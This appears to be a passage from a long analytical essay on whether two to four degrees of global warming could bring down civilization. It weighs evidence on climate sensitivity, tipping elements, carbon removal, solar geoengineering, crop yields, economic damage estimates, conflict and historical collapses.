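If aerosols cooled the planet more than scientists thought, the net heating was smaller, so the climate must be more sensitive to have warmed as much as it did. Hansen and colleagues tried three histories of aerosol cooling. All three can reproduce the warming from 1970 to 2005, with climate sensitivities of about 3 to 3.5 °C, 4.5 °C and 6 °C. Hansen's team prefers 4.5 °C, which also fits their reading of the ice ages. Hansen and Kharecha (2025), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, are more than 99% confident that sensitivity is above 3 °C.

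That confidence looks too high. *Emergent Constraints on Climate Sensitivity and Recent Record-Breaking Warm Years* uses temperature data that include the record years to estimate the transient response, the warming at the moment carbon dioxide doubles after a steady rise. Its estimate is about 1.8 °C, the same as the IPCC's best estimate. The ice-age evidence can also be interpreted differently. According to the blog post *Climate Sensitivity*, a 2024 study by Cooper and colleagues corrected for the uneven pattern of ice-age cooling and got a sensitivity of 2.1 to 4.1 °C.

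Satellite measurements of the planet's energy imbalance, the gap between the heat it absorbs and the heat it sheds, give Hansen some support. In *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity best simulate the magnitude of Earth's energy imbalance*, Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen (2026) compared these measurements with 30 climate models and found that models with sensitivities of 3 to 5 °C fitted best. Most of the models also underestimated how fast the imbalance has grown. The new evidence makes a sensitivity well below 3 °C less likely, while 4.5 °C remains possible but unproven. Hausfather's 841 model versions already include sensitivities of up to about 5 °C, so even if Hansen is right, warming in the Medium scenario would probably fall near the top of the published range and not far beyond it.

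The recent acceleration in warming may not last. Hausfather (2026), in *Global warming has accelerated, but will that acceleration continue?*, estimates that people caused 0.30 °C of warming per decade between 2014 and 2024, and expects the rate to fall to about 0.23 °C by 2030 on a path close to current policies. Aerosol pollution hides some warming, and cleaner air explains about 60% of the increase in the rate since 2000, but each bit of hidden warming can be exposed only once. By his central estimate, the remaining aerosols hide about 0.5 °C. If Hansen is right, they hide more, and replacing coal plants with solar farms will expose more warming before warming stops.

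### Does the world end in 2100?

Most climate forecasts stop at 2100, but warming continues for as long as people emit carbon dioxide. Hausfather and Wallace-Wells wrote in *The New York Times* in September 2026 that, on today's policies, the chance of reaching 3 °C is about even by 2100 and three in four by 2150, and the chance of passing 4 °C by 2150 is about one in four. Hausfather (2026) added in *My new NYT op-ed on climate change risk* that the chance of passing 4 °C by 2150 is about 70% in the High scenario.

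Pielke saw this as a return of RCP8.5. He pointed out that the High scenario's cumulative emissions by 2150 are almost the same as RCP8.5's by 2100, so it produces similar warming. He also objected to the phrase "conventional modeling of today's policies and pathways". Energy models produced the new scenarios only up to 2100. The designers then extended them with simple rules so that scientists could study slow changes such as melting ice sheets. Van Vuuren and colleagues themselves thought energy models were of limited use that far ahead.

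Pielke is right about where the numbers come from, but we don't need an energy model to conclude that warming would continue. He reports that the Medium scenario's extension adds about 1,300 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2100 and 2150, an average of 26 billion a year, which is less than the 34 billion emitted in 2100. Those 1,300 billion tonnes would add about 0.6 °C by the straight-line formula, raising the central estimate to 3.5 °C.

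The "one in four" is the share of model versions that pass 4 °C if people are still emitting 26 billion tonnes a year in the 2120s. The formula can't be used to predict whether they will be, and nobody has put a probability on it. After another century of progress in clean energy, it seems a pessimistic assumption. The High scenario's assumption is even more pessimistic, since Pielke's chart shows its emissions still rising in 2150.

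The op-ed's warning about what happens if emissions never reach net zero is therefore sound, but readers could easily mistake its odds for a forecast. Warming that arrives fifty years later is also less dangerous in some ways, because people have more time to adapt, but the delay helps much less with ice sheets, which respond to warmth over centuries.

### Three tipping elements

The climate could also turn out worse than a central forecast because of tipping elements, which are parts of the climate system that can shift to a new state and be hard to shift back. In *Climate Change & Longtermism*, Halstead considers three the most worrying: the Atlantic overturning circulation, the West Antarctic ice sheet and low clouds over the oceans. Even Hansen's team, which is more alarmed than most climate scientists, rejects the idea that runaway feedbacks explain the recent acceleration in warming.

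In a 2022 paper in *Science*, David Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimated thresholds for the first two. The figure for clouds comes from a 2019 study by Tapio Schneider, Colleen Kaul and Kyle Pressel.

| Tipping element | Best estimate of threshold (range) | Time to play out | Medium scenario in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic overturning | 4 °C (1.4–8) | About 50 years (15–300) | 2.9 °C, inside the range |
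| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5 °C (1–3) | About 2,000 years (500–13,000) | 2.9 °C, well past the best estimate |
| Low clouds | About 1,200 parts per million of carbon dioxide | Years to decades | About 600 parts per million |

**The Atlantic overturning circulation** carries warm, salty water north near the surface. The water loses heat to the air, becomes dense enough to sink, and flows back south at depth. Rain, meltwater and warming all make the northern surface water lighter, so less of it sinks. The circulation also brings the salt that helps the water sink, so a slowdown can cause further slowing. A shutdown would cool north-western Europe, dry out the region around the North Atlantic, and probably weaken the monsoons.

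Researchers disagree about how close this is. In 2021 the IPCC had medium confidence that the circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100. Hansen and colleagues think a shutdown is likely within 20 to 30 years unless people act to reduce warming, because by their estimate more meltwater is reaching the North Atlantic than previously thought. Jonathan Baker and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that the circulation weakened but survived in all 34 climate models they tested, even under extreme conditions, because winds around Antarctica kept pulling deep water to the surface.

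Another 2025 study, led by Sybren Drijfhout, is less comforting. In its simulations, which continue past 2100, the deep northern circulation shut down in every model under very high emissions and in some under intermediate or low emissions. Deep mixing in the northern seas collapsed around the middle of this century, decades before the shutdown. The studies conflict less than they seem to, because Baker counts a weak, shallow remnant as survival, while Drijfhout looks at whether water still sinks in the north. Europe's climate depends mostly on that northern sinking. Lower emissions reduce but do not eliminate the risk of losing it.

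**The West Antarctic ice sheet** rests largely on ground below sea level that slopes downward inland. Floating ice shelves at its edge hold back the ice behind them. When warm seawater melts the shelves from below, the edge retreats into deeper water, where the ice is thicker and flows into the sea faster. Once the retreat begins, it can continue without further warming. Losing the whole ice sheet would raise the sea by several metres.

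Kaitlin Naughten and colleagues found in 2023 that the sea around the most vulnerable glaciers is likely to warm about three times as fast this century as it did in the last, and by a similar amount whether the world meets the Paris goals or follows a middle path for emissions. It may therefore be too late for emissions cuts to save this ice sheet, but they can still affect how fast it melts and how much other ice follows, which matters a great deal to coastal cities. Halstead mentions a possible 5 metres of sea level rise in 100 years, but the shortest time in Armstrong McKay's range is 500 years.

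The loss of **low clouds** is the risk that clean technology has most clearly reduced. Stratocumulus clouds cover about a fifth of the tropical and subtropical oceans and reflect much sunlight. They lose heat from their tops, and the cooled air sinks and stirs up moisture from the sea, which sustains them. Carbon dioxide and water vapour above the clouds slow that heat loss. In Schneider's simulation, the clouds broke up at about 1,200 parts per million of carbon dioxide, adding roughly 8 °C of warming, and did not return until the concentration had fallen far below that level. The simulation covered a small patch of sky and represented the rest of the climate crudely, so the threshold is very uncertain.

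The distance to that threshold is easier to estimate. One part per million of carbon dioxide weighs about 7.8 billion tonnes, so going from 426 to 1,200 would mean adding about 6,000 billion tonnes to the air. Even if the oceans and land absorbed so much less that three quarters of emissions stayed in the air, people would have to emit about 8,000 billion tonnes, more than twice the High scenario's total to 2100. The old SSP5-8.5 scenario came close to the threshold, at over 1,100 parts per million. Under any of the seven new scenarios, the clouds would survive this century unless the simulation is badly wrong.

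### Taking carbon dioxide back out of the air

If the climate turns out to be unusually sensitive, carbon removal could bring the temperature back down. People can plant forests, burn crops for energy and bury the carbon dioxide, spread crushed rock that reacts with the gas, or filter it from the air with machines (direct air capture).

All the new scenarios in which warming peaks and declines rely on removal. Hausfather adds up how much each one needs between 2024 and 2150. The last column applies the straight-line formula to his totals:

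| Scenario | Total removal (billion tonnes) | Average per year (billion tonnes) | Warming avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 655 | 5 | 0.3 °C |
| Low | 1,360 | 11 | 0.6 °C |
| Medium-low | 1,450 | 11 | 0.7 °C |
| High-to-low | 1,480 | 12 | 0.7 °C |
| Low-to-negative | 2,360 | 19 | 1.1 °C |

Stephen Smith and colleagues estimated in *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (2024) that people were removing about 2.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, nearly all of it by planting and managing forests. Newer methods removed about 1.3 million tonnes, roughly one four-thousandth of the average yearly removal in the Very low scenario. Including forests makes current removal look closer to the scenario's than it is. Hausfather's totals count land only when it absorbs more carbon dioxide than it releases, and land use as a whole still releases more than it absorbs because people clear and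 burn so much land.

In the Low-to-negative scenario, direct air capture alone removes about 16 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2100, some 12,000 times the total from all the newer removal methods in 2024. Solar output has grown by a larger factor since the early 1980s. But solar companies sold something their customers wanted, and buried carbon dioxide is of no use to whoever pays for it. Governments would have to keep buying removal permanently, or force polluters to.

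The machines also need energy, roughly 2 megawatt-hours of heat and electricity per tonne in current designs. Capturing 16 billion tonnes a year would therefore take 32,000 terawatt-hours, about as much as all the electricity the world now generates in a year. Very cheap solar power would help more here than in almost any other use.

Underground storage is also limited. In 2025, Matthew Gidden and colleagues proposed a "prudent" limit of 1,460 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, with a range of 1,290 to 2,710 billion. The Low and High-to-low scenarios each bury about 800 billion tonnes by 2150, which is within that limit. The Low-to-negative scenario buries about 1,750 billion, which is above the limit but within the range. Some removal methods, such as spreading crushed rock, avoid the limit because they don't store carbon dioxide underground.

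Removal is also too slow for an emergency. In the Low-to-negative scenario, removal exceeds emissions by at most about 25 billion tonnes a year. That would cool the planet by 0.11 °C per decade according to the formula, less than half the current rate of warming. A more sensitive climate would cool somewhat faster, because each tonne removed would undo more warming, but reversing one degree would still take most of a century.

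### Reflecting sunlight

Solar geoengineering could cool the planet within a year or two. In the best-studied method, aircraft would release sulphur dioxide in the stratosphere, about 20 kilometres up, where it forms droplets that reflect a little sunlight. Large volcanic eruptions cool the planet in the same way. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put about 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and Hansen and colleagues estimated the resulting cooling at about 0.3 °C. Most of the droplets were gone within two years.

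Models suggest that releasing roughly 10 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year into the stratosphere would cool the planet by about 1 °C. That is a small share of what people already emit, but droplets in the stratosphere last for a year or more, while pollution near the ground washes out within days. Wake Smith of Yale estimated in 2020 that this would cost about $18 billion a year for each degree of cooling. Existing aircraft cannot carry enough to that height. A single large country could afford the programme, which creates a political problem because one government could change the weather for everyone.

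Reflecting sunlight would leave several problems untouched:

- Carbon dioxide would keep making the oceans more acidic, which harms corals and shellfish.
- Rainfall would not return to its old pattern. Sunlight drives evaporation, so a dimmed planet has less rain than an undimmed one at the same temperature. Rainfall over land dropped sharply in the year after Pinatubo.
- Low clouds could still break up. In a 2020 simulation by Schneider's team, reflecting sunlight only raised the threshold to about 1,700 parts per million.
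- Sulphur droplets would slow the recovery of the ozone layer.

The greatest danger comes if the releases stop, because the carbon dioxide would still be there and the warming the releases had masked would return quickly. Hansen and colleagues estimate that the planet reaches about 40% of its full response to a change in heating within 10 years and about 60% within 100. If a programme had kept the planet 1 °C cooler for a century, stopping it would bring back about two thirds of that degree (40 ÷ 60) in a decade, which alone is more than twice the present rate of warming.

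Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that this risk is easy to overstate. The droplets take months to fall out, so another country with spare aircraft could take over before much warming returned. Any government facing the rebound would have a strong reason to do so. Their argument is convincing for a strike, a sabotaged airfield or a change of government, but much weaker for a world war or a pandemic that left no country able to fly the aircraft. The rebound would then hit societies already in ruins, which Seth Baum and colleagues called a "double catastrophe" in 2013.

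The longer a solar geoengineering programme has to run, the more likely such a disaster becomes. To end a programme that masks 1 °C of warming without temperatures rebounding, people would first have to remove about 2,200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. That would take about 90 years at the Low-to-negative scenario's peak rate, and more than 200 years at 10 billion tonnes a year. Solar geoengineering could give people more time if the climate outcome is bad, but they could safely stop using it only after large-scale carbon removal.

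## Whether two to four degrees of warming could bring down a civilization

If two to four degrees of warming brought down a civilization, it would most likely do so by damaging something that societies depend on. Researchers have mostly studied the effects of warming on harvests, incomes and wars. They know a good deal about harvests, disagree enormously about incomes, and know little about how warming would affect wars between major powers.

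### Harvests after farmers adapt

Researchers who forecast crop yields used to assume that farmers would adjust to a hotter climate either perfectly or not at all. *Impacts of climate change on global agriculture accounting for adaptation* (Hultgren et al., 2025) measured how much farmers do adjust. It used yields of six staple crops from 12,658 regions, which grow two thirds of the world's crop calories, to compare how yields respond to weather in places with different climates, incomes and irrigation. Heat does less damage where farmers are used to it, because they have changed their crop varieties, planting dates or use of fertiliser. The paper's forecasts assume that yields in regions that become hotter or richer will respond to weather as yields in similar regions do now.

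Hultgren and colleagues found that each degree of warming cuts world production by about 120 kilocalories per person per day, or 4.4% of recommended consumption. Going from today's 1.4 °C to the 2.9 °C of the Medium scenario would therefore cut production by about 180 kilocalories per person per day. Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability's *Climate change cuts global crop yields, even when farmers adapt* reports that yields would be 8% lower by 2050 whatever happens to emissions. By 2100 they would be 11% lower if emissions fall quickly to net zero and 24% lower if emissions keep rising. The 24% figure assumes emissions like those of RCP8.5, so the loss by 2100 on today's path is probably between 11% and 24%.

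Hultgren's team estimates that adaptation and rising incomes would offset about a third of the losses in 2100 under the highest emissions, but only 12% under moderate ones. Adaptation offsets more of the losses in crop models. *A global dataset for the projected impacts of climate change* reports an average simulated loss of 11% without adaptation and 4.6% with it. Those models assume that farmers will make certain changes, while Hultgren's team estimated what farmers actually do, so the team's lower estimates of the benefit are probably the better guide to what will happen without extra help.

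The largest yield losses are in rich breadbaskets with mild climates, where farmers have little experience of heat. Under the highest emissions, maize yields in the United States fall by about 45%. Yields in the poorest regions fall by 28%, largely because of losses in cassava. Families there have less money to buy food to replace what they can't grow. Rice yields hardly fall, because rice benefits from warmer nights.

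All these losses are relative to a world without the warming, in which farming would keep improving. World cereal yields have roughly tripled since 1961, which is growth of about 1.8% a year. The table shows how food production per person in 2100 would compare with today's if the population grew from 8.2 to 10.2 billion and farmland stayed the same:

| Yearly yield growth from better farming | No climate loss | 11% climate loss | 24% climate loss |
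|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +70% | +51% | +29% |
| 0.5% | +17% | +4% | −11% |
| 0% | −20% | −28% | −39% |

If yields grew at even half their past rate, people would have more food than today despite the warming. If progress in farming nearly stopped, a 24% loss from climate change would make a serious shortage much worse. Farmers feed a large share of their maize and soybeans to animals, and people could eat some of that instead, but rich people buying meat can outbid poor people buying grain.

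*A meta-analysis of projected global food demand* (van Dijk, Morley and colleagues, 2021) pooled 57 studies of the world's food supply. Across five possible futures, the projected change in the number of people at risk of hunger from 2010 to 2050 ranges from −91% to +8%. Including climate change raises the upper end to +30%, but the difference is not statistically significant. Hunger therefore depends more on income, inequality and population than on climate, at least until mid-century.

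Halstead's *Climate Change & Longtermism* illustrates its claim that people will eat more than today even at 4 °C with a chart from van Dijk's study, but that study ends in 2050, when warming will be about 2 °C. The *Summary of John Halstead's Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change* quotes an estimate that heat stress at 2 °C would cost 0.3% of the world's maize. Hultgren's team expects an 8% loss by 2050. Their figure covers all staples and includes effects other than heat stress, but the gap is wide enough to make Halstead's evidence on crops look too optimistic. His conclusion about average food supply probably still holds because of the growth in yields.

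### Several bad harvests at once

Farmers and governments have decades to respond to a slow decline, but not to a sudden shortage. The world relies on a few large producers. According to *Multi-hazard exposure and vulnerability drive rising agricultural risk in global breadbasket regions*, the United States, Argentina, Europe, Russia and Ukraine, China, India, Australia, Indonesia and Brazil together grew 56% of the world's wheat and maize and 73% of its soybeans in 2012.

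Bad weather can hit several major grain regions in the same summer. The jet stream, a band of fast winds high above the northern mid-latitudes, sometimes settles into five or seven large bends, which can hold heat over some regions and rain over others. Kornhuber, Lesk and colleagues (2023), in *Risks of synchronized low yields are underestimated*, studied five regions that grow about two thirds of the world's maize and wheat. In years with repeated seven-bend patterns, yields were 2 to 3% below trend on average and up to 7% below it in East Asia. Climate models reproduce the winds but underestimate the heat and drought beneath them, so the simulated loss across the five regions was close to zero.

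That is a blind spot, although a loss of 2 to 3% is small compared with what a civilization could survive. Kornhuber's team also found no trend in how often the patterns occur, and the models do not project the patterns to get stronger.

Drought could be a larger danger. Bevacqua, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Moderate global warming does not rule out extreme global climate outcomes*, compared 42 climate models at 2 °C of warming. In some models, droughts that used to affect the breadbaskets in 20% of years affect them in more than 70%, while in others they are no more frequent than before. In ten models, drought at 2 °C is well beyond the average across all the models at 4 °C. Bevacqua's team want other researchers to check whether these ten are physically plausible, and dry soil does not always mean a failed crop, since farmers can irrigate. But the result weakens the assumption that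 moderate warming guarantees moderate droughts.

*Land–atmosphere feedbacks contribute to crop failure in global rainfed breadbaskets* reports that the average wheat breadbasket lost about 15% of its yield in its worst 25% of years. If every major wheat producer on the list above lost 15% in the same year, the world's wheat harvest would fall by roughly 8%. World wheat stocks usually equal about a third of a year's use, but China holds nearly half of them. The rest of the world could therefore cover one such year, perhaps two, if countries with grain kept selling it.

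Simultaneous crop failures are more likely than they sound. The review *Weather Extremes Shock Maize Production* reports that the yearly chance of damaging weather in all maize breadbaskets at once rose from 0.8% to 1.1% in data from 1961 to 2016. At 1.1% a year, the chance of at least one such year by 2100 is about 56%, even without further warming. The weather in such a year might not be extreme everywhere.

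### Losses of income from under 5% to over 50%

Economists estimate the cost of warming in the two ways that Halstead compared. Structural models add up the damage sector by sector, while statistical studies extrapolate from past weather. MIT's *How much will climate change affect the world economy?* (2026) reports that structural models mostly put the loss from 3 °C of warming at less than 1% to 5% of world output, while statistical estimates run to 10, 20, 30% or more.

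Much of the gap comes from how long the damage lasts, as *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) explains. If a hot year lowers output and the economy then catches up, economists call it a level effect. If the economy never catches up, it is a growth effect, and every hot year adds to the loss. Suppose that one extra degree costs 0.5% of output in the year it occurs. If the warming lasts 75 years, the loss at the end depends on the type of effect:

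- Level effect: 0.5%
- Growth effect: 1 − 0.995⁷⁵ ≈ 31%

The evidence cannot easily separate temporary from lasting effects on growth, because a country's growth often varies by several percentage points for reasons unrelated to weather. *Economy-wide and international spillovers of the economic impacts of climate change* (Chepeliev, van der Mensbrugghe and Vandyck, 2026) shows how much the choice between them matters. A statistical estimate that assumes temporary effects gave nearly the same loss by 2050 as the paper's sector-by-sector method, about 0.4 to 0.6% of world output.

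Another reason for the gap is that most statistical studies compare countries with one another, which removes any effect they all share in a given year. Bilal and Känzig (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, instead tracked what happened after years when the whole planet was unusually warm. They estimate that a permanent rise of 1 °C lowers world output per person by more than 20%, compared with 1 to 3% in earlier work. They attribute about half of the effect to extreme heat, drought, wind and rain, which follow global temperature more closely than local temperature.

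In their revised version of January 2026, they estimate that 3 °C of warming by 2100 would leave output per person 53% lower than it would otherwise have been, with a 95% interval of 29 to 77%. Owen and Schneider (2026), in *The Global Versus Local Identification of Macroeconomic Damages*, put the loss at 45%. Darnell (2025), in *New UNSW research reveals dramatically higher loss of GDP under 4°C warming*, reports that Neal (2025) and two co-authors also added global weather to a model of economic growth, which raised the projected loss at 4 °C from about 11% to 40%.

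Global temperature usually differs from its trend by only two or three tenths of a degree, so Bilal and Känzig had to extrapolate from small fluctuations. They also had only one planet to observe, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a warm year from that of a recession or an oil shock in the same year. They controlled for such events and got similar results in several periods, which strengthens the evidence for an effect but leaves its size uncertain.

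The most widely reported estimate of the economic damage from climate change no longer stands. In 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz wrote in *Nature* that climate change would cut world income by 19% within 26 years. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that critics found anomalies in the data for Uzbekistan, and that removing them brought the projected loss for 2100 from 62% into line with earlier studies. Schötz (2025), in *Matters Arising*, objected that the study underestimated its uncertainty, because regions in the same economic zone share booms and slumps and so are not independent observations.

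The three researchers retracted the paper on 3 December 2025 and planned to resubmit a revised version, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025). The revision gives a loss of 17% and a wider range, but Schötz says it does not fix the problem he raised. In June 2026, Owen and Schneider still described the paper as retracted.

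Howard and Sterner (2026), in *Methodology Matters*, combined 105 estimates from 38 studies into a formula, where T is the warming in °C:

loss of output (%) = 0.62 × T^1.5 + 1.78 × T^1.5 (if catastrophic impacts are included) + 2.0 × T (if warming slows growth)

At 3 °C the three terms are 3.2%, 9.2% and 6.0%, or about 18% in total. When Howard and Sterner replaced the retracted study with its critics' corrected version, the growth term roughly halved and lost its statistical significance. The catastrophe term matters most for collapse but is also the least certain, with a margin of error wide enough to include zero.

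None of these losses is a fall from today's income. They are relative to an economy that would otherwise have grown until 2100:

| Loss by 2100 | Where the figure comes from | Income per person if growth would have been 2% a year | If 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Top of most structural models at 3 °C | 4.3 times today's | 2.0 times |
| 18% | Howard and Sterner, all terms, 3 °C | 3.7 times | 1.7 times |
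| 53% | Bilal and Känzig, central estimate, 3 °C | 2.1 times | 1.0 times |
| 77% | Bilal and Känzig, top of the range | 1.0 times | 0.5 times |

Even a 53% loss spread over 76 years is equivalent to growth of 1% a year instead of 2%. That would be very harmful, especially to poor countries, but governments have survived slow growth before. On these figures, lost income could cause a worldwide collapse only with a loss near the top of the range, slow growth to begin with, or something the models omit.

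Jennifer Morris, an MIT researcher who reviewed structural models of climate damage, says economists have no estimates for effects through ecosystems, crime or migration, and that mass migration after a famine could be very large. Council on Foreign Relations writers add that models based only on temperature miss rising seas and extreme rain. But Morris also thinks statistical studies can overstate the damage, because people adapt better to a lasting change in climate than to one unusually hot summer. For example, businesses install air conditioning, farmers switch crops and tourists come in spring.

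### Climate and war

Warming can make civil war more likely, mainly by damaging farming. When crops fail, young men lose work and have less to lose by joining an armed group, food prices rise in the cities, and the government has less tax revenue for relief or soldiers' pay.

The effect of climate on conflict has so far been modest. Solomon Hsiang, Marshall Burke and Edward Miguel pooled 60 studies in 2013 and found that conflict between groups rose by about 14% for each standard deviation of warmer weather or more extreme rain. Critics led by Halvard Buhaug disputed how the three had chosen and combined the studies. By comparison, James Fearon and David Laitin found in 2003 that a country with $1,000 less income per person than a similar one had 41% higher odds of a civil war starting in a given year. They thought this was mostly because poor states have weak police, armies and local administration.

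In 2019 Katharine Mach and colleagues questioned eleven experts who had disagreed in print. Their best estimates were that climate had influenced 3 to 20% of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century. They all ranked low development and weak states as more important. They put the chance that climate substantially raises the risk of conflict at 13% with 2 °C of warming and 26% with 4 °C. Syria shows why it is hard to be more precise. A severe drought preceded the civil war that began in 2011, and farming families moved to the cities, but researchers still dispute how many moved because of the drought and whether they contributed much to the uprising.

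War between major powers would be far more dangerous, and there is hardly any research on how climate affects it. Researchers can compare hundreds of civil wars, but major powers have not fought each other openly on a large scale since the Korean War ended in 1953. There is some evidence for Halstead's route from failed harvests to civil war to a wider war, because countries in civil conflict get into more military disputes with other countries. But there are too few cases to measure how often that leads to a war between nuclear powers.

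### What happened to earlier societies

Climate stress has preceded several famous collapses. The end of the Classic Maya kingdoms, roughly between 800 and 1000, coincided with droughts, and people abandoned most of the great southern cities. In 2018, Nicholas Evans and colleagues estimated from the chemistry of lake sediments that rainfall in the Maya lowlands fell by 41 to 54% during those droughts. But Chichén Itzá, in the drier north, flourished for part of that time, and millions of Maya people live in the region today.

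The seventeenth century allows a closer comparison between societies because much of the world cooled at once, though only by a few tenths of a degree on average. In China, drought and famine helped rebels bring down the Ming dynasty in 1644, after the government failed to pay its soldiers. Japan also had a severe famine in the early 1640s, but its ruling Tokugawa family stayed in power for another two centuries. The Dutch Republic had its golden age during this cold period, partly by selling grain to neighbours that were short of it.

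Dagomar Degroot and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2021 that researchers had concentrated on disasters and neglected societies that coped. If historians study the droughts that preceded collapses and ignore those that did not, drought will look much more dangerous to states than it was.

The nearest precedent for simultaneous harvest failures in a connected world is the drought of 1876 to 1878, caused partly by a very strong El Niño. Harvests failed in India, northern China, Brazil and parts of Africa, and some 50 million people died, about 3% of humanity. Railways and steamships could have carried food to many of them, but merchants exported grain from India during the famine and the colonial government gave little relief. The British Empire survived, as did China's Qing dynasty, which lasted until 1912.

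Most people in these societies farmed, so a long drought reduced both their food and the government's tax revenue. An industrial country earns most of its income outside farming and can import grain, which is a strong reason to expect it to cope better. But past societies mostly faced temporary or regional climate changes, and no state has lived through 3 °C of global warming in two centuries. History can therefore show which weaknesses are dangerous, but it cannot be used to estimate how often states would collapse under that much warming.

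### Storms, heat and crop breeding

Bangladesh is the clearest example of successful adaptation. A cyclone in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people there. Cyclone Sidr, of similar strength, killed about 3,400 in 2007, and Cyclone Amphan killed a few dozen in 2020. The country was still poor, but it had built concrete shelters and embankments, and tens of thousands of volunteers carried warnings to villages.

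Burgess, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *The economics of climate adaptation optimism*, argue that economic development often affects disaster death rates, crop yields and incomes more than the climate does. All three have improved for decades despite the warming. They object that pessimistic studies measure how much harm each extra degree does and ignore this improvement. They are right that the overall level of harm matters more than the harm per degree for judging the risk of collapse. But steady improvement in ordinary years is little evidence of what would happen in a year when several things go wrong together.

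Air conditioning has been similarly effective against heat. Alan Barreca and colleagues found in 2016 that the effect of very hot days on American death rates fell by about 75% between the first and second halves of the twentieth century, and that home air conditioning explained almost all of the drop. But the IEA estimated in 2018 that only 8% of the 2.8 billion people in the hottest parts of the world had air conditioning. Cheap solar power suits cooling well, because cooling needs peak on sunny days, and batteries can keep a fan or a small unit running into the night.

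Humid heat sets a harder limit. People cool themselves by evaporating sweat, which works less well in moist air. The wet-bulb temperature, the lowest temperature a wet surface can reach by evaporation, reflects both heat and humidity. Scientists long assumed that a healthy person could survive a wet-bulb temperature of up to 35 °C for several hours. In experiments published in 2022, Daniel Vecellio and colleagues found that young, healthy volunteers doing light activity in humid conditions began to overheat at about 31 °C. Above the limit, shade and a fan are not enough, so people without air conditioning, such as rice farmers and builders at work, have to stop working.

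The death toll could be very large without approaching the thresholds for global catastrophe. According to the summary of Halstead's report, a high-end estimate for heat is around 5 million extra deaths a year, which is likely too high. Over fifty years, that would be 250 million deaths, about a third of the 800 million that Kemp and colleagues use as their lower threshold, and spread over a longer period.

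Breeders and farmers can also keep adjusting crops. *Global crop yields can be lifted by timely adaptation of growing periods* notes that American maize yields rose despite the warming, partly because farmers sowed earlier and chose varieties that grow for longer. There is less room for this in the hottest places. *Climate change threatens crop diversity at low latitudes* finds that even 1.5 to 2 °C of warming would give some cropland near the equator a climate in which none of the 30 crops studied is now grown. The share of such land increases considerably above 2 °C. Farmers in cooler countries can use seeds from hotter ones, but farmers in the hottest places need varieties that do not exist yet, and they usually have the least money to buy them.

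### Dependence on power grids and trade

The same technologies can make people more vulnerable when they fail. In 2023 Brian Stone and colleagues simulated a several-day blackout during a heatwave in Phoenix, Arizona. They estimated that about 800,000 people, half the city, would need emergency care and roughly 13,000 would die. Nearly all homes in Phoenix have air conditioning, so few people there have any other way to cope with such heat.

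Long blackouts over large areas are rare. When Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, engineers restored nearly all of it by the next morning. A storm or heatwave that damaged many transformers would be worse, because they can take more than a year to replace. Solar panels and batteries can reduce this risk if households and hospitals can run them separately from the grid, but many rooftop systems shut down when the grid does, and the equipment for running independently costs extra.

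Charlotte Janssens and colleagues estimated in 2020 that climate change would leave up to 55 million more people undernourished in 2050 at today's level of trade, 73 million if countries could not adapt through trade, and 20 million if governments removed many of the remaining trade barriers. Most countries already adapt by importing food, which needs no new inventions.

But governments can take it away quickly. Will Martin and Kym Anderson attributed about 45% of the rise in world rice prices from 2006 to 2008 to governments that restricted exports or cut import taxes to protect their own consumers. India, the largest rice exporter, banned most exports of ordinary white rice in July 2023, when it feared a poor monsoon, and lifted the ban in 2024. Chepeliev and colleagues calculate that damage passing between countries through trade increases the world's losses by only 1 to 6%. This is good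 evidence that trade does not spread much damage by itself, but their model assumes that markets keep working and that trade can shift to other suppliers, so it does not cover the export bans that worry Kemp and colleagues.

So far technology has saved far more people from the weather than it has endangered, but it may also replace frequent local disasters with rare and much larger ones. A city that buys food from five continents can get through a drought that would leave a self-sufficient village hungry, but it can still go hungry if many harvests fail or its suppliers stop selling. Grain reserves and agreements to keep exports open would protect against this, and they depend more on governments than on technology.

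### Why economic models cannot settle the odds of collapse

Projections from models fitted to small changes rely on the assumption that the same relationship holds far outside the range of the data, as Bilal and Känzig state. Damage might instead accelerate when power grids, crops or states reach their limits, or slow down as people adapt.

Curtin and Burgess (2026), in *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship*, argue that better statistics cannot remove the problem. The effect of heat on income differs between places and changes as people grow richer, so each country and period would need its own estimate. There are too few data for that, so economists have to assume that some of the differences do not exist. Curtin and Burgess recommend caution in using any of the estimates, but they do not conclude that warming is harmless.

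*Cargo Cult Climate Economics* (Pielke, 2026) describes Curtin and Burgess's tests of three influential studies. The best known, by Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel in 2015, projected a 23% loss of global income by 2100 without climate action. Removing six unusual observations weakened the estimated effect by more than a fifth, and the effect vanished in data from after 2000. Pielke goes further than Curtin and Burgess by dismissing the whole approach, which he has long criticised.

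The unusual observations include economic disasters unrelated to the weather, such as the Soviet collapse. These are the closest the data come to societal collapse. Economists measuring the ordinary effect of temperature have good reason to leave them out, but the remaining data describe states that kept working. A formula estimated from those data can represent a gradual fall in output but not a government losing control of its territory.

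Halstead's point that a very fragile world would probably have collapsed already does not settle the matter either. Suppose the yearly chance of a worldwide collapse has been a constant p for the past 200 years. The chance of seeing no collapse would be (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which stays above 5% for any p up to about 1.5%. At 1.5% a year, the chance of collapse within a century would be 78%. So the record alone can rule out only a very large risk, and the world had warmed by less than 1 °C for nearly all of that period.
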